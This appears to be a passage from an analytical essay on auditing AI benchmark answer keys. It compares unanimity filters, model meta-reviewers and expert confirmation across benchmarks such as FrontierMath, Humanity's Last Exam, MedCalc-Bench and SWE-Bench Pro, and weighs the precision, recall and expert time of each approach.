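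Requiring unanimity is the obvious reason for the low number of false flags. Only 84 of the 1,140 cybersecurity flags were unanimous, so Yue and Vance's rule would have discarded the other 93%. Three of the ten models in the cybersecurity audit had only eight billion parameters. When a flag needs only half the votes, a few weak models that make the same mistake can supply many of them. When the vote must be unanimous, one strong model that answers correctly is enough to prevent a false flag.

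Unanimous models can still be wrong, especially on hard questions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight candidate models agreed at once on 55% to 59% of the questions in three medical benchmarks, and 13% to 22% of their unanimous answers contradicted the key. On the much harder MedXpertQA, 79% of the unanimous answers contradicted it. Some of those keys may be faulty, but it is unlikely that most of them are.

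The number of models matters too. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) applied a unanimity rule with only three models to MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. The rule flagged 134 questions (8.9%), about seven times Yue and Vance's rate. When two models were wrong on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% for answers paired at random from different questions. The paper therefore counts the 134 questions as candidates rather than errors.

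The kind of question can affect a filter's results as much as the choice of filter. Guo examined VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs that ten people each answered, and called an official answer disputed if at most four of the ten had given it. Among questions that every model failed, the official answer was disputed for 79% of open questions and 52% of questions about numbers, but only 1% of yes/no questions. A maintainer who tested this filter only on open questions would greatly overestimate how often it finds disputed answers among yes/no questions. Similarly, results on MMLU may not carry over to rating software flaws, because many MMLU questions have a well-documented answer that strong models know, whereas rating a flaw takes judgment.

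Requiring unanimity also lowers recall. Yue and Vance's questions included 85 whose keys MMLU-Redux had already corrected, and the twelve models unanimously rejected only 34 of those keys, so the filter missed the other 51 (60%). A single dissenting model is enough to hide an error, and it might dissent only because it had memorised the faulty key. A maintainer who wants to find more errors could lower the threshold, but would then need a second stage that can reject hundreds of false flags, as the search did in the cybersecurity audit.

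### Second reviewers that rarely overrule the first

The audit of medical questions in *From Small to Large* closely resembles a review by a reviewer and a meta-reviewer. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the keys of 612 questions: 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, the 107 that all twelve models had missed, and 60 random ones that all twelve had answered correctly. The researchers shuffled the three groups together. Claude saw each question, its options and its key, but not its group or any model's answer. It chose its own answer before rating the key.

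Claude flagged 136 questions. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the answer key, re-examined each flag and upheld 125 (92%). None of the 60 questions that every model had answered correctly was among them.

Very few of these flags require a new key, at least among the questions on which the leading models disagreed. Claude flagged 68 of those questions, and 60 of the flags were upheld. Of those 60 questions, four had a wrong key and two had an outdated one, so a script that replaced all 60 keys would have been right in about six cases. Another 39 questions were ambiguous or flawed, and 15 had a correct key but an equally defensible alternative.

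The other 65 flags that stood were on questions all twelve models had missed. On 94 of the questions missed by all twelve, at least eight models had agreed on the same non-key answer, and Claude's objection to the key stood for 59 of these (63%). Claude's own answer matched the models' shared answer in 45 of the 59. In the other 14, it objected to the key for a different reason or preferred another answer, so replacing the key with the majority's answer may be wrong even after a reviewer has confirmed a problem.

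Removing the 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. Some of that rise was automatic, because about half of the removed questions had been missed by every model. The order of the models stayed the same, except that DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had been tied with DeepSeek V4 Pro, moved slightly ahead of it.

The 92% survival rate could mean that Claude was usually right or that the second reviewer agreed too easily. *Unanimously Wrong* gives a reason to suspect the latter. It instructed models to play devil's advocate against 746 unanimous answers, and none of the answers changed. When the models also received retrieved evidence against the answer, they abandoned 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. The evidence had nearly the same effect with a neutral instruction, while irrelevant documents changed only 1% of the wrong answers.

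Telling the meta-reviewer to defend the answer key may achieve little unless it also searches for evidence that supports the key. Even when shown counter-evidence, the models kept at least 73% of their wrong answers. Those models and their task differed from the medical audit's, so the figure does not apply directly to it.

The 60 easy questions are a useful check, since flags on them would have shown that Claude was objecting at random. But they don't measure how often Claude wrongly objects to the answer keys to hard questions, where false flags are most likely. The researchers have released all the flagged questions, with both sets of reasons, for clinicians to review.

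Agreement was even higher in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), in which AI agents checked whether the passages supplied with 135 questions about Mexican regulations supported the stored answers. Most questions received a quick check. Whenever that check found that a passage expected to contain the answer did not fully support it, a second agent looked for support the first had missed. The second agent upheld all 22 of these verdicts. A program also confirmed that every quotation the agents relied on occurs in the text.

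The program rules out invented quotations, but an agent could still misread a real one. No independent specialist has verified the answers or the agents' verdicts. The agent that upheld all 22 verdicts may have had nothing to correct, or it may tend not to overrule other agents. Giving it a few deliberately wrong verdicts would help show which.

### An audit of labels that models wrote

In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) released ten people's conversations with an AI companion, totaling 27,218 messages. Models produced the stored labels for 1,533 test items, each built around a message from one of the ten people. Each label records whether a good reply needs information from earlier in the relationship and, if so, which messages contain it.

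During labelling, after a model proposed a link between a message and something earlier, a later step checked the link against the source and discarded it if the source did not support it. In its final pass, this step matched 1,544 stored claims about the people to things they seemed to be referring to and kept 752. The final difficulty category differed from a quick guess made before these checks on 685 of the 1,533 items.

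These checks rejected far more than the agents in the Mexican audit did. Because the checks could remove proposed links but not add any, their mistakes can only make the past seem less necessary than it is.

Behnam and colleagues also commissioned an audit outside the labelling procedure. It flagged 443 of the roughly 1,530 items, and manual checks confirmed between half and three quarters of the flags, depending on the group. A faulty instruction to the auditor caused hundreds of false flags.

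Errors of this kind are especially dangerous in a two-stage review because a meta-reviewer with the same instruction would probably confirm them, even if the model came from a different company. Repeating the audit with that instruction would also reproduce them. They are easy to catch early, so someone should read a random sample of flags before the full audit runs. If a quarter of all flags share one cause, a sample of 20 will almost certainly include at least one of them and will usually include several.

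### One reader with the documents

Zhang describes no separate model or expert that confirmed the corrections to MMLongBench-Doc in August 2026. They rest on readings of the documents. The 106 changes break down as follows:

| Fault | Changes |
|---|---|
| Faulty or ambiguous question | 38 |
| Wrong answer | 26 |
| Incomplete answer | 16 |
| Key says "Not answerable", but the document has the answer | 14 |
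| The benchmark supplied the wrong document | 10 |
| Key has an answer, but the document doesn't support one | 2 |

Several of the wrong answers came from misreading tables and charts. One annotator counted 17 table entries instead of 15 by treating cells that ran onto a second line as two entries. Others multiplied a survey percentage by the wrong number of people, or copied a figure from the neighbouring row. Zhang considers copying errors like this the hardest to spot, because the copied figure is plausible. A reviewer that didn't open the document would have little reason to mark the answer wrong.

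Repairing a question was sometimes harder than finding its fault. One question asked for a company's "total debt", but its accounts list several kinds of borrowing and lease obligations separately. Zhang added "all debt plus all lease liabilities", which settled whether to include leases. But a note to the accounts disclosed another $41 million of short-term borrowing, which "all debt" would literally include. The final wording names the exact balance-sheet lines to add up.

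The roughly 95 disputed keys that Zhang left unchanged all belong to questions that ask for a count or a list. The corrected benchmark has 356 such questions, so about 27% of them have a disputed key. Zhang fully audited the other types of question, but not these, partly because a document's extracted text is often not enough to settle the answer, as when a question asks how many icons are on a page.

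If half of the disputed keys are wrong, about 47 errors remain, nearly twice the number of plainly wrong answers that Zhang corrected, but if only a tenth are wrong, about ten remain. Someone would have to check the pages to tell which estimate is closer. Almost all of the uncertainty concerns the questions where a reliable key matters most for evaluating models.

Sometimes the source can't settle the question. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) checks 27 questions about contracts, online discussions and similar material against their sources. The sources supported ten of the answer keys, three were borderline, and 14 were invalid or lacked enough support. One question depended on an exhibit redacted from the contract. Another listed options A to D with no text. A third treated a step as required when the contract only allowed it.

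Seventeen of the 27 questions were chosen for a reason and only ten were controls, so the 14 faulty ones can't be used to estimate the error rate of the whole set. Of the original 80 questions, 24 remain unresolved because neither of two models could find a single answer that the source supported.

### One auditor for 168 benchmarks

Auto Benchmark Audit, which Wang and colleagues released in May 2026, is much broader than these audits but has no second stage. It used Claude Opus 4.7 to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, some drawn from the announcements of five recent frontier models and the rest from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. The audit reported at least one major fault in 8,819 tasks (25.7%) and only minor faults in another 15.1%.

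A major fault is supposed to make the task unsolvable. The category includes wrong keys, missing instructions, required software that the task doesn't supply, and tests that reject correct work. Mathematics had the lowest rate of major faults, at 13.2% of tasks, and about two thirds of those faults were in the instructions. The rate was 41.5% for medical benchmarks and 42.2% for those on safety and alignment.

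Wang and colleagues checked the auditor's precision in several ways. They counted a finding as an exact match if it described the same fault that the maintainers, experts or reviewers had identified, and as a partial match if it overlapped with such a fault.

| What the findings were compared with | Findings | Exact matches | Exact or partial matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' repairs to Terminal-Bench 2 | 24 | 58.3% | 70.8% |
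| Experts' corrections to BIXBench | 28 | 50.0% | 71.4% |
| Known faults in ScienceAgentBench | 27 | 40.7% | 51.9% |
| Manual review of major faults in 12 benchmarks | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Manual review of minor faults in the same benchmarks | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Manual review of major faults in SWE-bench Verified | 25 | 92% | 96% |

The figures in the first three rows are probably too low, because the lists of known faults are incomplete. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks for agents, the auditor also flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers had not fixed. Wang and colleagues checked the findings on seven of these tasks by hand and judged 73% of those findings correct.

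The maintainers' repairs also provide the best evidence on recall, because the maintainers had not seen the audit. They had repaired 21 separate faults, and the auditor found 14 of them exactly and three in part. The repairs may be incomplete, so the auditor could also have missed faults that the maintainers missed.

The manual reviews are more favourable but small. With 73% of 56 findings fully confirmed, the true precision on those benchmarks could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 83%. The 56 findings also come from 12 prominent benchmarks, while the headline figure covers all 168. The 92% precision on SWE-bench Verified is for the version of the audit that also reads recordings of model runs. OpenAI's audit had found many faulty tests in that benchmark, which makes high precision easier to achieve.

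If 73% of the flagged tasks have a major fault, the share of faulty tasks would be about 19% instead of 25.7%. This estimate is rough. It may be too low because the auditor reported 14,024 major faults in the 8,819 tasks, and a task with several reported faults is faulty even if only one is real, or too high if precision is lower on the less prominent benchmarks. The medical rate of 41.5% looks particularly high beside the audit in *From Small to Large*, where only 20% of 612 questions kept a flag, even though most had been included because models struggled with them. The two audits cover different benchmarks and define faults differently, but the gap is a reason for maintainers of medical benchmarks not to assume that two in five of their answer keys are wrong.

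Giving the auditor more evidence changed many of its verdicts. On eight benchmarks, Wang and colleagues compared the basic audit with the version that reads recordings. On average, the basic audit rated as major only 53% of the faults that the version with recordings rated as major. Some faults, such as software that fails without an error message, appear only when a model attempts the task. But a single pass is a poor basis for editing a benchmark, because almost half of the major verdicts depended on which files the auditor read.

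Removing the flagged tasks raised models' average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Some of that increase comes from removing tasks that nobody could solve, and some may come from removing hard but sound tasks. A meta-reviewer could distinguish these by trying to show that each flagged task can be solved as written. For many programming tasks, it could prove this by producing a solution that passes the tests.

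## Audits in which human experts confirm the errors

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. A model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression, so a fixed rule can mark it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days.

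On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid but held back new scores until people had reviewed the flags thoroughly. The corrected version came out on 12 June.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (the hardest) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems before the review | 300 | 50 | 350 |
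| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems after the review | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Tier 4 had a slightly lower error rate than the easier tiers, but Epoch AI removed 7 of its 19 faulty problems, compared with 5 of 128 in the easier tiers. This is probably because repairing a problem requires finding the right answer, which may take days at this level.

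The final count of 147 faulty problems is about 30 more than the third of the problems that the review had flagged in May. The AI-assisted review was still running then, so the models, and not just the human reviewers, may have found many of the later errors. The counts also don't show how many flags the reviewers rejected.

Earlier human reviewers had found far fewer errors. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed a second time. The second reviewers found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems but assumed 10% to be cautious. If the second reviewers used the same definition of an error as the 2026 review, they found only about an eighth of the errors in their sample. They may have read the author's solution without solving the problem themselves, and a reader can miss a small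 mistake in a plausible solution. A model that solves the problem from scratch is more likely to get a different number from the author's.

### What the correction did to FrontierMath scores

GPT-5.4 Pro set a record of 50% on Tiers 1–3 under the old answer key, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. If no answer to a faulty problem could earn a point, even a perfect solver would have scored only 57%. The real maximum score was probably somewhat higher, because a correction can fix a problem's wording without changing its answer.

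The errors also distorted estimates of what models could not do. By October 2025, models had collectively solved 57% of the problems. After allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, Epoch AI concluded that about 20% were likely too hard for the models of the time. The later count of errors suggests that they could account for most of the unsolved problems, although the unsolved problems and the faulty ones may not be the same.

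Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. It reports that correcting them raised all models' scores but left their ranking similar. Anthropic's then newly released Claude Fable 5 led the corrected benchmark with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on the old Tier 4. The model scored about 75% on the corrected version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The corrections and removals can't explain the whole rise, so some of it must come from different test settings or from luck between runs. Two Tier 4 problems are public and don't count toward the score, so 35.4% means 17 of 48. After the removals, 41 problems counted, and Epoch AI had corrected at most 12 of them. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 before and solved all 12 afterwards,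 and none of the 17 problems it originally got right had been removed, it would have scored 29 out of 41, or 71%.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. If its models had memorised those solutions, correcting so many of them should have lowered the models' scores. The scores rose instead, which is mild evidence that the models had not memorised the solutions.

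### Asking the people who wrote the questions

The mathematicians behind the Leipzig benchmark recorded more clearly which check found which errors. Forty-nine of them wrote its 100 questions in April and May 2026. Each contributor had to write out a full solution, and in several cases this exposed a mistake in the answer. Contributors could also read one another's questions and solutions, and their discussions led to further corrections, some major.

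An LLM then reviewed every submission for typos in the mathematics, inconsistencies, missing content and faulty reasoning. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* reports that the LLM flagged 16 possible mathematical problems, and the organisers emailed the question writers about them. The writers revised the wording of 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and three questions were removed from the benchmark. If each change answered a separate flag, 15 of the 16 flags led to a change. That is high precision for finding something worth fixing, but most of the flags would not matter to a maintainer who cares only about wrong answers.

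The review also missed at least four wrong answers in the key. They were found later, when strong models attempted each question several times and their answers differed from the key. The authors changed three of the four to GPT-5.5 Pro's answer and the fourth to something else. Always using GPT-5.5 Pro's answer would therefore have corrected three and replaced the fourth with another wrong answer. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they illustrate why a reviewer should both read a question for faults and solve it.

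Authors remember which construction they meant when a question's wording allows two, information that a second model lacks. They are also easy to consult soon after the benchmark's release. The Leipzig contributors, who were not paid for their questions, had written them only weeks earlier. A maintainer of a ten-year-old benchmark may be unable to find the authors or get an answer from them.

Questions that every model had failed went back to their writers for review. Three corrections matched GPT-5.5 Pro's answers and may have raised its score, which was 88 out of 100 after the changes. But the runner-up in that round, Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think, solved 56, so three questions could not have changed their order.

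### Why estimates for Humanity's Last Exam differ

Estimates of the error rate among the biology, chemistry and health questions in Humanity's Last Exam range from 18% to about 30%. The highest estimate comes from FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature. In 2025, it used an agent called Crow and independent experts to check the 321 chemistry and biology questions that have no images.

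Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers (roughly 96 questions) and supported about 50% (roughly 160). The other 20% (roughly 64) were "nuanced", meaning that the verdict depended on interpretation.

Published evidence that contradicts an answer key is strong grounds for a flag, but it doesn't always mean the key is wrong. Two papers may disagree because they studied different organisms or conditions, and the question's author may know of later work. Published support doesn't prove the key right either, because another answer may also have support. The Decoder reports the FutureHouse figure as the share of answers that are "incorrect or misleading", which is a broader category than wrong keys. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of the questions.

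Phan and colleagues, who made the benchmark, found a lower error rate in a health-focused subset, where experts disagreed with 18% of the answers. The figure rises to 25% if a single expert's objection is enough to count a question, a rule they consider close to the one FutureHouse used.

| What counts as a problem | Share of the questions checked |
|---|---|
| Disagreement in a review by several experts | 18% |
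| An objection from any one expert | 25% |
| Contradiction by published research | about 30% |
| Contradiction or a "nuanced" verdict | about 50% |

The number of experts matters because each one adds false objections. Suppose three experts each independently object to 5% of sound questions. About 14% of the sound questions will receive at least one objection, but fewer than 1% will receive two or more. Requiring a majority therefore removes nearly all the false objections. It also misses real errors that only one of the three has the background to recognise, and such errors must be fairly common in a benchmark on narrow research topics.

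These figures apply only to the 321 questions, which make up about 13% of the exam's 2,500. Most of the rest don't depend on the biological or chemical literature. If 30% of the 321 answers were wrong and all the others were right, the error rate for the whole exam would be about 4%.

HLE-Verified, a revision from February 2026, sorts the items into verified, revised and uncertain. The share of revised items does not measure the rate of wrong keys, because a revision may fix only the wording. The uncertain category lets readers compute a lower and an upper limit for the number of faulty items. With only two categories, every doubtful item would have to count as either right or wrong.

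### Physicians and MedCalc-Bench

Models produced most of the original MedCalc-Bench answer key. GPT-3.5 matched patient notes to medical scores, GPT-4 extracted the measurements from the notes, and scripts did the arithmetic. In the audit by Ye and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 279 of the 1,047 stored scores (26.6%) in at least four of its five runs.

Some of the faults are easy to understand. In one item, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, another protein, and extracted a value that no living patient could have. A script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, counted one component twice. Another item applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low. For items like the last one, Ye and colleagues suggest keeping the question and changing the key to "not available", so that a model earns the point by declining to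 calculate.

For the second stage, in which Gemini recomputed every score, Ye and colleagues also accepted a new label if only three of the five runs agreed and a fourth came very close. That produced labels for 887 items. Of these, 220 differed from the stored score by more than 5%, and Gemini judged another 66 impossible to compute. Together, the 220 and the 66 make up 27.3% of the test set.

The two stages gave almost the same error rate, which Ye and colleagues take as a sign that the result doesn't depend on how they set up the models. But the two stages could have similar totals without flagging the same items. If Gemini consistently misapplied a scoring rule, that would also produce errors in both stages.

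#### What the physicians changed

Three physicians, all co-authors, then worked out the scores for 50 of the items on which the old and new labels differed most. Each item went to one physician, who in most cases saw neither label. The physician's answer agreed with the new label on 37 items (74%) and with the old one on 10 (20%). On items with numerical answers, the average difference between the label and the physician's answer was 72.7% for the old labels and 20.1% for the new ones, measured as the difference between the two numbers divided by their mean.

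Replacing all 50 old labels with Gemini's would have added 27 correct labels overall but left 13 that a physician rejected. A second model might have caught some of the 13, but it might equally have repeated Gemini's reading of the rule. The standard for agreement was also lenient, because a difference of one point counted as agreement for whole-number scores below 20. One point is a large difference on a scale such as CURB-65, a measure of pneumonia severity that runs only from 0 to 5.

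The physicians' answers also helped correct items that the physicians had not seen. When an answer exposed a consistent mistake in how Gemini applied a score, the researchers corrected the same mistake in other items that involved that score. This makes good use of an expert's time, but a physician's mistake could spread the same way.

Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the original labels are likely wrong or impossible to compute, but "at least" seems too strong. The physicians agreed with the old label on a fifth of the items they checked. If that share held for all 286 disputed labels, about 229 would be faulty, or 22% of the test set. The 160 items on which Gemini's runs gave conflicting answers probably include more faulty labels, so the true figure could still be above 27%.

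In February 2026, Ye and colleagues tested four frontier models on the 887 items, and the models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% under the original labels. Frontier models scored 16 to 23 points higher with the new labels. Gemini produced most of the new labels without a physician's review, and its five runs had to agree on each one. Other models probably either get such items right too or make the same mistakes on them, so part of the gain may be agreement between models rather than accuracy. Ye and colleagues also tried to reproduce the MedCalc-Bench results that Anthropic reported when it launched Claude for Healthcare. Their attempt suggests that the company used the original labels, which would have made its models look worse than they were.

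#### Training on the old and new labels

Developers also use benchmark labels to train models, and a wrong label then rewards a wrong answer. To test the effect, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on the same 4,593 items. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward when its answer matches the label. The only difference was that one copy was trained with the original labels and the other with Gemini's new ones.

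| Test | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items with physicians' answers, before training | 28% | 28% |
| The same 50 items, late in training | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 test items, marked with the new labels | 62.6% | 71.4% |

The result on the physicians' items is the most convincing because neither copy was trained on the physicians' answers. Gemini alone produced the new training labels, without human review, yet they were evidently better than the old ones. The third row is weaker evidence because both copies were scored against the kind of label that only one of them was trained on.

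The 13.5-point gap on the physicians' items is about seven items out of 50. Ye and colleagues give a 95% interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points, but this seems to reflect variation between saved versions of the two models, not the uncertainty from having only 50 items. They also chose those items because the old and new labels differed greatly, which makes the effect of the labels look larger than it would on an ordinary sample. On three other medical test sets, the advantage was about one point.

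### How much expert time the audits used

Coding benchmarks use tests instead of an answer key, and people may need to read a good deal of code to judge those tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. In each task, a model has to change a software project so that hidden tests pass. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher, who made the final ruling, judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. In a parallel review, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 tasks (34.1%) were judged broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The two reviews differed most over tests that let incomplete work pass. This was the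 fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents' review assigned it to 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so some of those may be broken too.

The published accounts give numbers of items more often than hours, but even these differ greatly.

| Benchmark | Items in the benchmark | Items people checked after a model's flag or disagreement | People per item |
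|---|---|---|---|
| MedCalc-Bench | 1,047 | 50, plus a spot-check of 7 | 1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 286 | 5 |
| Leipzig | 100 | 16 flags, then later disputes | Usually the author |

The engineers did about 1,430 reviews and the physicians did 50. At half an hour per review, that would be about 715 hours for the engineers and 25 for the physicians. On MedCalc-Bench, models did most of the work, and the two stages took more than 36,000 runs, including those that produced the training labels. Ye and colleagues designed the process this way because physicians' time is harder to buy than computing time.

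Having one physician review each item is cheap, but it provides no way to distinguish a faulty label from a physician's mistake. Suppose each expert misjudges whether the key is wrong on 10% of items, independently of the others. A majority vote of five would err on about 1% of items. Two experts, with a third to settle disagreements, would err on about 3% but need only 2.2 readings per item on average. The second arrangement seems like the better tradeoff for most benchmarks.

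Even one full reading of FrontierMath takes a lot of expert time. If each problem takes four hours to solve, solving all 350 would take 1,400 hours, while solving only the third that the models had flagged by May would take about 470. Checking a specific objection can be much quicker than solving the problem. If a model reports a wrong sign in the fourth line of a solution, a mathematician can look at that line first. But the expert then has to read the model's argument, which may influence the verdict.

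### Whether experts defer to the model

A rushed expert may accept a confident, well-written objection without checking it properly. If this happens often, human confirmation does little more than give the model's mistakes an expert's authority.

OpenAI guarded against this by having the engineers judge each task from the problem statement, tests and reference solution before reading the model's analysis. The engineers called more tasks broken than the agents' review had, so they were not just repeating its verdicts. However, none of the 286 tasks had "not broken" as its most common label. The filter may have been very accurate, or the engineers may have expected faults even before reading the analysis, because they knew every task had been flagged. Including some unflagged tasks would have helped distinguish these explanations.

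The MedCalc-Bench audit allows a small comparison between open and blind review. In the spot-check, a physician chose seven flagged items from his own field, read Gemini's criticism of each, and agreed with all seven. In the later, mostly blind review, the physicians' answers contradicted the old label on 40 of 50 items, or 80%. This comparison can't settle whether the physician in the spot-check deferred to Gemini. If 80% of flags are right, seven out of seven would still happen about 21% of the time, and the two sets of items came from different stages.

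The study by Huang and colleagues provides better evidence. Its specialists accepted 80% of a model's correct challenges to their labels and 17% of its mistaken ones. At those rates, an expert reviewing the 40 true flags and 95 false ones in the earlier example would accept 32 true flags and about 16 false ones. Precision would be about 66%, compared with 88% for the meta-reviewer in that example.

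Using both would be much better, with the expert reading only the flags that the meta-reviewer had confirmed. About 27 true flags and one false flag would remain, a precision of 97%, but recall would fall to 54% because the expert also rejects some true flags. The actual precision may be lower, because false flags that have already convinced a model are probably more persuasive than average, and experts may accept more than 17% of them.

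Experts can also be too reluctant to accept a correction, especially to a question they wrote. The Leipzig authors don't seem to have been, since nearly every flag led to a change. In mathematics, an author can check the disputed step, so neither pride nor a fluent argument should have much influence. Deference is a greater risk when the verdict depends on judgment, as with the "nuanced" questions in Humanity's Last Exam or an incomplete set of patient notes.

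It is safest for experts to write down their own answer before reading the model's evidence, and to record their verdict both before and after reading it. If an expert often changes verdicts after reading the evidence, someone should check those changes separately. Answering blind can also reveal that an item has no settled answer. For example, the engineers who recomputed the ELT-Bench columns often disagreed with one another as well as with the model. When problems take days to solve, experts can't realistically attempt every flagged item blind, but a maintainer could ask them to do so for a random sample.

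A maintainer could also measure deference directly by adding false flags, each with a persuasive argument, to the items that experts review. Half of the experts would see the argument, and the other half would see only the question and the two candidate answers. The test would need a fair number of items, because even if experts accepted 17 of 100 false flags with the argument and 7 of 100 without it, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 1 to 19 percentage points.
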